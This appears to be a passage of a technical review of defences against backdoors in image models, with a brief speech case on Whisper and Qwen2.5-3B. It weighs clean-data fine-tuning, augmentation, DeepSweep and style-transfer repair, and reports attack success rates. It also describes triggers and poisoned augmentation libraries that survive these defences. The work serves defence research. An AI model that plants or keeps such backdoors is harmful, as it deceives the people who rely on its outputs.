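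$$L(\text{clean images}) + \beta\,L(\text{clean images shifted by } s_p),$$

with the correct labels in both terms. Each clean image now provides an approximate triggered example with its true label, which is the kind of example that would have repaired the two-weight model quickly.

Iwahana and colleagues tested clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10% against six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, blended, WaNet, input-aware and LIRA, which learns a faint trigger. The average ASR fell from about 99% or more to below 3% for every dataset and clean-set size. BadNets on CIFAR-10 was an exception, although they describe the ASR as nearly zero throughout. Its ASR was 3.5% with 500 images, 10.9% with 2,500 and 14.2% with 5,000, so the repair got worse as the clean set grew. This may be chance, because their results table gives only one figure for each setting, with no spread.

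Clean accuracy was much more sensitive to the size of the clean set than the attack success rate (ASR) was. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, average accuracy was 94.2% before the repair. It was 93.9% after a repair with 5% of the data, but fell to 70.2% with 1%, or 392 signs. At that size, the ASR was 0.0% for all six attacks, but the repaired models misclassified about three in ten ordinary signs on average, and they are unlikely to do better on signs with a trigger.

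Iwahana and colleagues attribute the loss on GTSRB to the complexity of the dataset, and suggest a clean set of at least 5% for such datasets. The weight $\beta$ could be just as important. They set it to 2.0 on GTSRB and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet, and found that raising it lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has fewer images per class at 1% (5, against an average of 9 on GTSRB), but accuracy fell by only 5.4 points. Since the ASR on GTSRB was already 0.0%, a smaller $\beta$ might have preserved much of the accuracy. A real defender cannot measure ASR, so would not have known that $\beta$ could be reduced.

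Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet did not rise steadily with more data either. It was 56.7% with 1% of the data, 58.9% with 5% and 55.1% with 10%, so doubling the clean set from 5,000 to 10,000 images lowered accuracy by almost four points. One possible reason is that the formula for $s_k$ requires a single shift to move every clean image into class $k$, so adding images can lengthen the shift but never shorten it. A longer shift makes the shifted images harder to classify correctly, and training the model to do so may disturb ordinary classification more. The larger set also led to twice as many updates, because the number of passes was fixed at 50.

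### Repairing a detector with 25 images

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns it a class. A backdoor can make it mislabel or miss an object that has the trigger on it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, repair detectors without knowing which of these failures the attacker chose. They search for a small change inside an object's box in a clean image that makes the detector either mislabel or miss the object, favouring whichever is easier. They then train the detector to find and label the object correctly despite the change.

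Their main experiments use about 5% of the training data, which is 500 images for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and 100 for MTSD, a set of street scenes with traffic signs. On Pascal VOC, the median ASR was 16.3% with 500 images and 26.9% with a quarter of that number. On MTSD it was 3.7% with 100 images and 10.8% with 25. The best of the older methods, adapted from image classification, left median ASRs of 94.5% and 65.3% with the full 5%. (An image can contain several objects, so 25 images may provide many more than 25 examples.)

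Dunnett and colleagues drew five random clean sets of each size, and the results varied more among the smaller sets. The attacker's goal also made a big difference. With 500 images on Pascal VOC, the median ASR was 12.6% for attacks that mislabel objects and 37.9% for attacks that make them disappear.

Dunnett and colleagues also report a counterpart of recovery accuracy, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds and labels correctly. With 5% of the data, the median share was 67.6% on Pascal VOC and 86.1% on MTSD. About a third of triggered objects on Pascal VOC therefore still went undetected or got the wrong label, which they list as an unsolved problem. The repair also reduced detection quality on clean images by up to ten percentage points more than the best older method.

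### The sizes side by side

The table lists the results for which both a percentage and a count are available. It also includes Iwahana and colleagues' tests of FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware method of Zhu and colleagues. ASRs from Iwahana and colleagues are averages over six attacks, and those from Dunnett and colleagues are medians. A dash means either that Sha and colleagues show the value only in a chart or that the method is a detector, which needs a different measure of clean performance.

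| Method | Dataset | Clean set | Images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues: plain fine-tuning, blended trigger | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50,000 | 97.8% | – |
| Super-fine-tuning, blended trigger, maximum rate 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50,000 | 8.1% | 93.7% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 10,000 | 4.4% | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 5,000 | 98.8% | – |
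| Super-fine-tuning, blended trigger, maximum rate 0.3 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | – | 88.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 5,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Iwahana and colleagues: latent reconstruction | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 | 1.0% | 90.6% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 2.4% | 92.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 3.0% | 92.6% |
| | GTSRB | 1% | 392 | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| | GTSRB | 5% | 1,960 | 2.4% | 93.9% |
| | GTSRB | 10% | 3,921 | 1.7% | 94.3% |
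| | Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 1,000 | 0.0% | 56.7% |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 5,000 | 0.4% | 58.9% |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 10,000 | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues: FT-SAM | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 2.0% | 92.9% |
| | GTSRB | 5% | 1,960 | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| Dunnett and colleagues: adversarial fine-tuning | Pascal VOC | 5% | 500 | 16.3% | – |
| | Pascal VOC | 1.25% | 125 | 26.9% | – |
| | MTSD | 5% | 100 | 3.7% | – |
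| | MTSD | 1.25% | 25 | 10.8% | – |

The amount of clean data a repair needs depends on the method, the dataset and the learning rate, so no single percentage or number of images works as a threshold. With 10% of CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning leaves the blended backdoor almost intact, while latent reconstruction removes it with 1%. With 5%, FT-SAM succeeds on CIFAR-10 but often fails on GTSRB. Depending on the learning rate, 5,000 images can be too few or plenty.

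### What changes the requirement

The number of classes mainly affects clean accuracy. A repair that disturbs the weights can make the model less accurate on any class, and correcting this requires clean examples of that class. With 392 signs spread unevenly over 43 classes, some classes have only a few examples. Some repairs still work with one example per class, which is possible only if they barely disturb ordinary classification.

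The choice of trigger mainly affects how well a repair removes the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model. Using 2,500 clean images for each CIFAR-10 model, they reduced the ASR to 0.8% for WaNet and 14.0% for the blended trigger, but it was still 100% for BadNets. Plain fine-tuning was enough against BadNets in two of the three papers compared earlier, but Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower as the patch. Attacks with the same name can evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are to remove.

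The repair also depends on which weights the defender updates. Developers often download an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and train only a small classifier on top of it. In one of Sha and colleagues' experiments, the encoder contained a backdoor, and training only the classifier left an ASR of 99.8%. Updating the encoder as well reduced it to 12.7% in one pass. If the defender freezes the layers that contain the backdoor, no amount of clean data can repair them.

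The clean data should also match the task the attacker chose, as an experiment on a model with several tasks illustrates. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked a vision model that infers its task from an example. For example, given a rainy photograph and the same scene without rain, the model removes the rain from the next photograph. The backdoor makes it produce a plain green picture when the trigger is present. Because the output is an image, the researchers measure how much worse it is on triggered inputs than a clean model's output on ordinary ones, instead of reporting an ASR.

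In the attack on rain removal, the trigger reduced the output's similarity to the correct picture by 52%. The drop was 54% after fine-tuning on 1% of the rain-removal data, and 52% after fine-tuning on 10%. Using all the data, about 13,000 images judging by the poisoning rate, reduced the drop to 16%. Fine-tuning on all of the roughly 20,000 images from a different task, labelling the regions of an image, left a drop of 44%. The full rain-removal dataset therefore worked better despite being smaller, but a defender usually doesn't know which task was attacked.

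In the attack on region labelling, the loss fell only from 90% to 88% with either 1% or 10% of that task's data, and to 73% with all of it. Abad and colleagues write that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from simpler tasks, including brightening dark photographs. Their figures don't support this for brightening, where the loss fell only from 36% to 34% with all the data. They also used five passes at every size, so the runs with 1% of the data had about a hundredth as many updates as the runs with 100%. The poor results with 1% may therefore be partly due to too few updates.

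A speech experiment varies the kind of clean data more directly. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by a particular person's voice. When that person speaks, the model outputs the attacker's phrase instead of a transcript. They then fine-tuned two models on clean speech: Whisper-medium, which only transcribes, and Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that accepts audio. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for two target speakers, the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. VoxPopuli is unrelated speech, while VoxCeleb is the source of the attacker's recordings of the targets.

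| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Any clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper. On Qwen, Krčo and colleagues report that unrelated speech lowered the attack success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average, and it hardly helped for Watts. Clean recordings of the target speaker removed the backdoor completely in both cases. These recordings are triggered inputs with correct labels, so the two-weight model predicts this result. With only two speakers, the difference between Patel and Watts could have many causes.

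A defender also needs clean data to check the result, and this can take more data than the repair. Suppose the owner of a GTSRB model has 392 trusted signs and holds back 100 to measure clean accuracy. If the true accuracy is 94%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 70% but not a loss of two points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 2,250 signs, more than the 5% clean set contains.

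## Which augmentations weaken a backdoor?

The same augmentation can stop one backdoor and leave another untouched. Its effect also depends on when the defender uses it, and there are three possibilities:

- During original training, a developer alters the training images, including any poisoned ones that an attacker has slipped in. This is no help to a company that already has a finished model.
- During repair, the defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on altered copies of the clean set.
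- At test time, the defender alters each new input just before the model classifies it. This requires no clean data and no access to the weights, but the backdoor stays in the model, so the defender has to keep altering inputs for as long as the model is in use.

These correspond to the three levels at which Guo and colleagues classify defences: the training dataset, the model and the input data.

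An augmentation that blocks a backdoor at test time may do nothing to weaken it when used in a repair. Mirroring a stickered stop sign moves the sticker to the other side, where it may not trigger the backdoor. Mirroring a clean stop sign produces another sign without a sticker, so fine-tuning on it would leave the backdoor in the two-weight model unchanged. Much of the evidence about individual augmentations comes from test-time experiments, which are quick because they involve no further training.

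### Moving, shrinking and recolouring a patch

A backdoor triggered by a small patch can be sensitive to the patch's position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3×3 patch in one corner as the trigger, then moved the patch on the test images. A shift of two or three pixels lowered the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the patch's grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

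They turned this into a test-time defence with two versions. One mirrors each image left to right, and the other shrinks it by four pixels and places it at a random position on a black background. On a ResNet-34, a common network design, mirroring lowered the patch's ASR to 0.8% and shrinking lowered it to 1.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.6% with mirroring and 91.4% with shrinking. Both versions also worked on a much fainter patch. However, a symmetrical trigger still had an ASR of 98.8% after mirroring, and only shrinking stopped it.

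Noise and colour changes hardly helped. Random noise strong enough to reduce clean accuracy to 36.4% still left the patch with an ASR of 100%. So did random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation. The colour result seems to conflict with the finding that a darker patch is less effective, but the patch in these later tests was white instead of grey and may have stayed bright enough to work. Li and colleagues suggest that neither alteration changed the patch's appearance much, and recommend geometric changes.

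The set-up used by Li and colleagues probably makes patches look more fragile than they are. They randomly cropped the training images before adding the trigger, so the patch always covered exactly the same pixels. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data can't ensure this. If the developer crops images at random during training, as is common, the patch shifts by a few pixels and the model learns to recognise it in several positions.

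### Augmenting poisoned training data

MixUp and CutMix both combine two training images and their labels. MixUp takes a weighted average of the images, so a blend of 60% truck and 40% deer is labeled 60% truck and 40% deer. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other and weights the labels by area. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tried both during original training on CIFAR-10. Their attacker put a 4×4 patch on images already in the target class, either all of them or 10% of them (1% of the training set). The table gives averages over four runs.

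| Training | ASR, all patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, 10% patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| MixUp | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

MixUp fades the patch and reduces the target class's share of the label in the same proportion, so the patch predicts the label as well as before. CutMix can make the patch less predictive. Because the patch covers only 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, a small rectangle may carry it into an image whose label is 90% deer, or cover it in an image whose label is 90% the target class. Borgnia and colleagues also point out that the rectangle's edge may cut the patch in two.

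The paper emphasises that CutMix raised accuracy by nine points, but it did so only in the more extreme attack, where every training image of the target class carried the patch. In that attack, the ordinary model apparently relied on the patch to recognise the class and failed on images without it. Failing on one class out of ten would explain its 85% accuracy. When only 10% of the images carried the patch, CutMix raised accuracy by one point.

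The ranking also depends on the attack. Borgnia and colleagues tested a form of poisoning that uses no trigger and instead makes faint changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. MixUp was the better defence here, reducing the attacker's success rate from 90% to 45%, while CutMix reduced it to 75%. When the attacker prepared the changes using models trained with the same augmentation, the rates were 72% with MixUp and 60% with CutMix. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the order of the two augmentations is uncertain, but knowing about MixUp clearly helped the attacker.

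Augmentation during original training can even make a backdoor harder to remove. If the developer mirrors and shrinks the training images at random, this includes the poisoned ones, and the model learns to respond to the trigger in all of those forms. Li and colleagues did this deliberately to build a stronger attack. The patch then kept an ASR of about 100% when the defender mirrored or shrank the test images, and the attack worked on photographs of printed pictures. Shrinking the images further than the attacker had done still weakened it. In general, a trigger that a model has learned under some set of transformations can survive those transformations later. (Li and colleagues poisoned 20% to 25% of the training data for their patches, which is a lot, and the gain in robustness may be smaller at lower rates.)

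### DeepSweep's search through 71 functions

In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched systematically for augmentations that help repair a backdoored classifier. Their defence, DeepSweep, fine-tunes the model on altered clean images and also alters the inputs at test time. They started with 71 functions, of which 22 move or drop pixels, 16 compress, filter or quantise the image, and 27 add noise or distort the colours. The remaining six are more elaborate transformations that researchers, including some of the DeepSweep team, had designed against adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters to fool an ordinary model).

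They assembled eight attacks and used three of them for the search:

- a watermark across photographs of celebrities, from a dataset called PubFig;
- a computed patch, a visible patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images with pixels chosen by an algorithm;
- a faint pattern, invisible to the eye, across the whole of a CIFAR-10 image.

The search had two steps.

1. Qiu and colleagues applied each function on its own to 200 clean and 200 triggered test images per attack, without any fine-tuning. They discarded functions that reduced clean accuracy below 70% on any of the three models, and kept the six with the lowest average ASR.
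2. They altered 10,000 clean images with all six functions, one after another, and fine-tuned each model on the results for five passes. Then they tried every combination of the six on the test inputs and kept the one with the lowest average ASR.

The table shows the ASR when each of the six chosen functions acts alone at test time, before any repair.

| Function | Computed patch | Faint pattern | Watermark |
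|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Random shift, rotation and rescaling | 25.0% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Median filter on a lightened image | 28.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| Median filter on a shrunken image | 50.5% | 67.0% | 83.9% |
| Random shrinking and padding | 62.5% | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| Median filter on a darkened, shrunken image | 64.5% | 71.5% | 99.0% |
| Optical distortion, which bends lines towards the centre | 99.0% | 97.0% | 89.0% |

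A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it. This removes small isolated details, so it can damage a small patch as well as fine noise. Shifting and rotating the image moves the patch from its usual place. A watermark spreads over the whole picture in larger strokes, so both kinds of change leave most of it recognisable. However, the watermark results come from a different dataset and network. The filter's window is 5 pixels wide, which covers much more of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image than of a typical face photograph, so image size may explain some of the difference.

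Optical distortion came sixth. Its three ASRs average 95.0%, although Qiu and colleagues report the average as 89.2%. Every function outside the top six must therefore have left an average ASR of at least 89% or reduced accuracy below 70% on one of the models. That is a poor result for a library of 71 functions, but Qiu and colleagues applied the rejected functions only at test time, and some might have been useful in fine-tuning.

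Even patches in the same corner can behave differently. Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSweep with simple mirroring at test time, which lowered the ASR to 9% or less for four square patches but left the computed patch at 97.5%. One possible reason is that they chose the computed patch's target class by showing the trigger to a clean model, so it may resemble that class wherever it appears. But Li and colleagues also tested a trigger computed from a clean model, and mirroring reduced its ASR to 0.7%. (Mirroring was a bad idea for the German traffic signs anyway: accuracy fell from 96.0% to 53.5%.)

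### What each part of DeepSweep contributes

The search selected three of the six functions for the test inputs: the random shift with rotation and rescaling, the median filter on lightened images, and the median filter on shrunken images. Qiu and colleagues then measured the parts of the defence separately. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Fine-tuning images | Test inputs | Faint pattern | Computed patch | Watermark |
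|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Unaltered | 98.5% (90.0%) | 99.0% (89.5%) | 100% (96.0%) |
| No fine-tuning | Six functions | 42.0% (61.0%) | 13.5% (64.5%) | 36.0% (40.0%) |
| Six functions | Unaltered | 39.0% (78.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) | 0.0% (90.0%) |
| Six functions | Six functions | 20.5% (79.0%) | 8.0% (80.5%) | 1.0% (84.0%) |
| Six functions | Three functions | 18.0% (81.0%) | 8.0% (82.5%) | 1.0% (91.0%) |

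Using all six functions at test time without fine-tuning severely reduces the model's accuracy, which drops to 40.0% on the face photographs. Some of the fall in ASR probably occurs because the model misclassifies all inputs more often. Fine-tuning on altered images makes the model more accurate on distorted inputs, so the defender can distort test inputs much more heavily.

Only the fine-tuning counts as a repair, and its results are mixed. On its own, it removed the watermark but left the faint pattern with an ASR of 39.0%. Qiu and colleagues also report that it left a square patch on the PubFig faces with an ASR of 100%, though it removed the watermark on that dataset. Adding the three functions at test time reduced the square patch's ASR to 1.5%. Training on a broad mixture of distortions therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stops responding to a simple trigger.

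DeepSweep lowered the average ASR for the eight attacks from 95.4% to 5.3%, but also lowered average clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. The best older defence in the comparison left an ASR of 38.9%, even though it was given the target class whenever it couldn't identify that class itself.

### How strong is the evidence for DeepSweep?

Each percentage is based on 200 images. The 18.0% and 20.5% for the faint pattern are 36 and 41 images, each with a standard error of nearly three points, so there is no clear difference between using three functions at test time and using six. The three-function version also had an advantage because it was selected as the best of 63 combinations on the same 200 triggered images per attack. In the published figures, it beats the six-function version by an average of 0.8 points, less than the one-point margin the search was supposed to require. The fall from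 39.0% to 18.0%, or from 78 images to 36, is too large to be sampling chance, so altering the test inputs did help against the faint pattern.

A more serious gap is that Qiu and colleagues don't report a control in which the same models are fine-tuned on the same 10,000 images unaltered, so the effect of augmentation can't be separated from the effect of further training. Their closest comparison prunes the model and then fine-tunes it for one pass, which left ASRs of 93.5%, 81.0% and 100% on the three search attacks. That suggests a real benefit from augmentation, but the comparison isn't fair because the augmented fine-tuning ran for five passes, and Sha and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone can determine whether fine-tuning works.

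The clean set is also large, although Qiu and colleagues call it small. 10,000 distinct images would equal 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, 28% of their traffic-sign data and 90% of the 11,070 training images in PubFig. A defender with that many trusted face images could reasonably train a model from scratch. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the augmentations would work for someone with a few hundred images.

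The search also relied on triggered images, which a real defender lacks. Qiu and colleagues therefore search on known attacks and hope that the results carry over to an unknown one. They checked this on five further attacks, one with a watermark and four with square patches in a corner. None used an invisible pattern, the kind of trigger that had best resisted the repair. They limit their claim to new attacks within categories already in the database, and they exclude triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a pair of glasses.

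The validation results also contain a mistake. In one table, the row for the CIFAR-10 watermark has the same six figures as the row for the faint pattern in the previous table, including an ASR of 18.0% after the defence. A later table gives 4.5% for the same watermark, with a different accuracy and starting ASR. The overall average of 5.3% is correct only if the watermark's ASR is 4.5%, so the earlier row is probably a copying error. For the attack in which each class has its own target, the later table also switches to the results with six functions at test time, where clean accuracy is 76.5% instead of 67.0%.

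Qiu and colleagues show encouraging heat maps for two triggered photographs, in which the repaired model bases its answer on the face instead of the trigger. But they don't report recovery accuracy, so we don't know how often the repaired models classify triggered images correctly.

### Triggers that affect the whole image

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, retested DeepSweep on a wider range of CIFAR-10 triggers. They had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing defences, because they were developing their own attack, which uses a uniform colour shift over the whole image as its trigger. However, one of them had also worked on DeepSweep. They compared DeepSweep with two defences that act only at test time, shrinking the image by two pixels with padding and JPEG compression. The table gives ASRs.

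| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | Shrinking | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Computed patch | 77.6% | 19.9% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| Faint pattern | 99.9% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| Blended picture | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Input-aware | 98.8% | 42.0% | 32.7% | 49.7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Reflection, as if in a window | 92.5% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
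| Instagram-style filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

DeepSweep did best on the computed patch and the faint pattern, the two kinds of CIFAR-10 trigger that Qiu and colleagues had used to choose its functions. The search may have fitted the defence to those attacks, although the faint pattern is evidently fragile, since the other two defences also stopped it.

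The BadNets ASR of 54.6% is much worse than the 1.5% to 4% that Qiu and colleagues had reported for square patches. Jiang and colleagues describe their version of DeepSweep as two augmentation methods, one for fine-tuning and one for test inputs, but don't name the functions. Their version was probably milder than the original, since it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points for the patch, whereas the original lowered it by 10 points for a square patch on CIFAR-10. If so, the retest understates how well the original DeepSweep works, but it also shows how much the defence depends on the exact functions and their strength.

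The last three triggers resisted DeepSweep and shrinking almost completely. Shifting or median-filtering an image doesn't change its overall colour, so functions that work against patch triggers leave a colour trigger intact. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which explains why it damages faint patterns and slight warping. It is less clear why it also defeats an Instagram-style filter.

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of colour augmentation against colour triggers. Random colour shifts at test time gave erratic results over 50 trials, because they helped only when the shift went in the opposite direction to the trigger. Random changes to hue and saturation during original training left ASRs between 82% and 97% on CIFAR-10, depending on how the attacker represented the colours. The poisoned images were still in the training data, however, so the model could learn the backdoor even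 with the augmentation. In a repair, colour shifts would make some clean images nearly identical to triggered ones while keeping their correct labels. This might work much better, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it. Style transfer, which repaints an image in the manner of another picture, changes both colour and texture and is the more common choice for repairs.

Geometric and colour changes are unsuitable for triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a pair of purple sunglasses, because the trigger remains in the image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes fine-tuning methods for models that link images with text. These methods generate plausible alternative examples to break the association between the trigger and the target. The survey reports that they achieve strong results against natural triggers but can be less effective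 when an attacker hides the trigger within ordinary variation in the data.

### When the augmentation is the trigger

An attacker can also use an ordinary augmentation as the trigger. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a malicious library that a developer installs to augment training images. The library applies one particular transformation to a random share of the images and secretly changes their labels to the target class. On CIFAR-10, rotating an image by 45 degrees or blurring it then activated the backdoor every time, and inverting the colours or turning the image upside down worked about 99% of the time. These models were trained with random mirroring and shifting, and their clean accuracy fell by two points at most. *BATT* (2022) also uses spatial transformations as triggers, partly because the resulting images look natural.

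Rance and colleagues expect augmentation to be less effective against these attacks, because a further transformation doesn't undo the first. That is plausible for test-time defences. If the trigger is blur, smoothing every input with a median filter might even activate the backdoor on clean images.

For repair, the opposite seems more likely. If the trigger is a blur, a defender who blurs clean images and keeps their correct labels unknowingly produces correctly labelled triggered examples, and fine-tuning on them should weaken the backdoor quickly. Rance and colleagues didn't test this, and the defender would still need to include the right transformation, at about the right strength, without knowing which one the attacker chose.

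## Does a smaller clean set need more augmentation styles?

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava repaired three backdoored classifiers, using clean sets of three sizes for each and repainting the images in varying numbers of styles. The smaller sets did not need more styles. However, using some styles rather than none often helped more when clean data was scarce. The evidence for both findings is limited, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

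### Content and style

Their method, ConFoc, trains a model to classify images by their content (shapes) and disregard their style (colours and textures). The defender makes several copies of each clean image in different styles, gives every copy the original's label, and fine-tunes the model on all of them.

The technique for making such copies, style transfer, goes back to *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), which combined the content of photographs with the style of paintings. Style transfer needs a second network to measure how similar two images are in content or in style. ConFoc uses VGG16, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. VGG16 shrinks its representation of an image at five points, losing detail each time, and ConFoc takes the features just before each point. Below, $F_l(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ at point $l$.

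To extract the content of a clean image $x$, the software starts from an image $z$ of random pixels and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the content loss,

$$L_{\text{content}}(z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_2(x),\,F_2(z)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and $\lambda$ controls how much information from $x$ the result keeps. The second of the five points gave the best content images.

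Measuring style requires ignoring where things are in the picture. The features at each point consist of channels, and each channel $f_i$ records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position $p$. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of channels and sums over positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_i(p)\,f_j(p)$$

Suppose one channel responds to yellow and another to vertical edges, in a picture with four positions. If both patterns appear in the first position, the channels' values might be (2, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the values at each position and adding the products gives 4 for yellow with itself, 9 for edges with themselves, and 6 for yellow with edges. Moving both patterns to the last position leaves all three sums unchanged. Moving only the edges changes the 6 to 0, because the picture no longer contains yellow edges. The Gram matrix, which contains these sums,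 therefore records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

To repaint a clean image $x$ in the style of another image $b$, the software again starts from random pixels and reduces a combined loss:

$$L(z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_j(x),\,F_j(z)\big) + \sum_{l=1}^{5} \mathrm{MSE}\big(G(F_l(b)),\,G(F_l(z))\big)$$

The first term, taken at one chosen point $j$, keeps the shapes of $x$. The second copies the colours and textures of $b$.

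A defender with $m$ clean images and $k$ styles gets $m$ originals, $m$ content images and $km$ styled copies, for a total of $m(k+2)$ training images. With 1,000 clean signs and four styles, that is 6,000 images, of which 4,000 are styled copies. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava needed 3.14 seconds to restyle one image, so 4,000 copies would take about three and a half hours. Training a separate network in advance for each style cut the restyling time to 0.015 seconds per image, or about a minute for all 4,000.

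The labels determine what a model learns from such images. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) describes an image with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon. A network trained on many such images comes to rely on shape if the labels follow the shape, and on texture if they follow the texture. ConFoc's styled copies keep the label of the image that supplied the shapes.

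### Why would restyling remove a white square?

Guo and colleagues describe the intuition behind ConFoc as helping the model forget features related to the trigger. But no clean image contains the trigger, whatever its style. In the two-weight model, an augmentation weakens the backdoor only if it changes the trigger feature, and restyling a clean sign will rarely produce a sharp white square in the corner. It may produce a pale patch there, which would weaken the backdoor if the backdoor responds to brightness or colour.

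One of Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava's results suggests that the backdoor responds to more than style. They restyled triggered test images and gave them to the unrepaired models, and the attacks still worked. The part of the trigger that mattered had survived restyling, so it was at least partly content. A model that classified images purely by content could still respond to the outline of a square, so learning to disregard style can't fully explain ConFoc's success.

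Guo and colleagues mention another intuition: adding random noise to the clean images makes the network change its weights more during repair, which helps remove the backdoor. Restyling may work the same way. If so, styled copies help mainly because the model initially classifies them badly, so they produce larger gradients than the familiar originals.

### Three backdoors

The first of the three test cases was a BadNets attack on a ResNet-34 trained on German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The dataset has 30 photographs of each physical sign. For 90% of the signs, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava put three photographs in the clean set, gave another three to the attacker, and used the remaining 24 only for training. The attacker's three went into the training data twice, once unaltered and once with the square and the wrong label, so the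 poisoning rate was 10%. In *Anomaly Detection and Security Deep Learning Methods Under Adversarial Situation* (2020), a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on ConFoc, Villarreal-Vasquez explains that the clean set and the attacker's set were the same size to test a defender with no more data than the attacker.

The other two cases were backdoored face-recognition models that Liu and colleagues had published with their Trojan attack, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. Of the 2,622 people in the dataset, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava kept only 40, all of whom the models recognised reliably, and collected 50 front-facing photographs of each. They call this clean set 5% of the original data because the dataset once had 1,000 photographs per person, but the set's 2,000 images are less than 0.1% of the full 2.6 million.

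The table shows the models before and after repair with the largest clean set and the best number of styles. The counts for the smaller sets are estimates from the published percentages.

| | BadNets | Square | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-set sizes, as percentages | 10%, 6.7%, 3.3% | 5%, 3.3%, 1.7% | 5%, 3.3%, 1.7% |
| Clean-set sizes, in images (approximate) | 3,500, 2,350, 1,180 | 2,000, 1,330, 670 | 2,000, 1,330, 670 |
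| Clean accuracy, before → after | 97.0% → 97.2% | 91.2% → 97.8% | 93.4% → 96.8% |
| Recovery accuracy, before → after | 8.4% → 96.5% | 2.7% → 96.8% | 18.6% → 91.3% |
| ASR, before → after | 93.8% → 0.0% | 99.7% → 0.5% | 81.2% → 0.8% |

(For the unrepaired BadNets and square models, recovery accuracy and ASR add up to slightly more than 100%. The recovery figures evidently include triggered images that already belong to the target class, which a backdoored model gets right.)

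Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava repaired each model repeatedly, first with the originals alone, then with content images added, and then with up to eight styles. Two styles were enough in all three cases, since by then the ASR was zero or nearly zero and both kinds of accuracy had levelled off. Recovery accuracy remained lower for the watermark, which they attribute to the watermark covering eyes, lips and other features the model needs. They don't report how well a model without a backdoor recognises watermarked faces, so 91% may be close to the best possible result.

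They then restyled the test images, using one style from the repair and two new ones. The repair now needed four styles, but the final results were nearly the same for all three test styles. The repaired models had therefore learned to ignore style in general, including styles they were not trained on. The repair also did not harm a traffic-sign model without a backdoor. After training with four styles, its accuracy on restyled signs was 98.4%, compared with 97.9% for the original model, a difference of two images out of 430.

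### Triggers in the defender's own style

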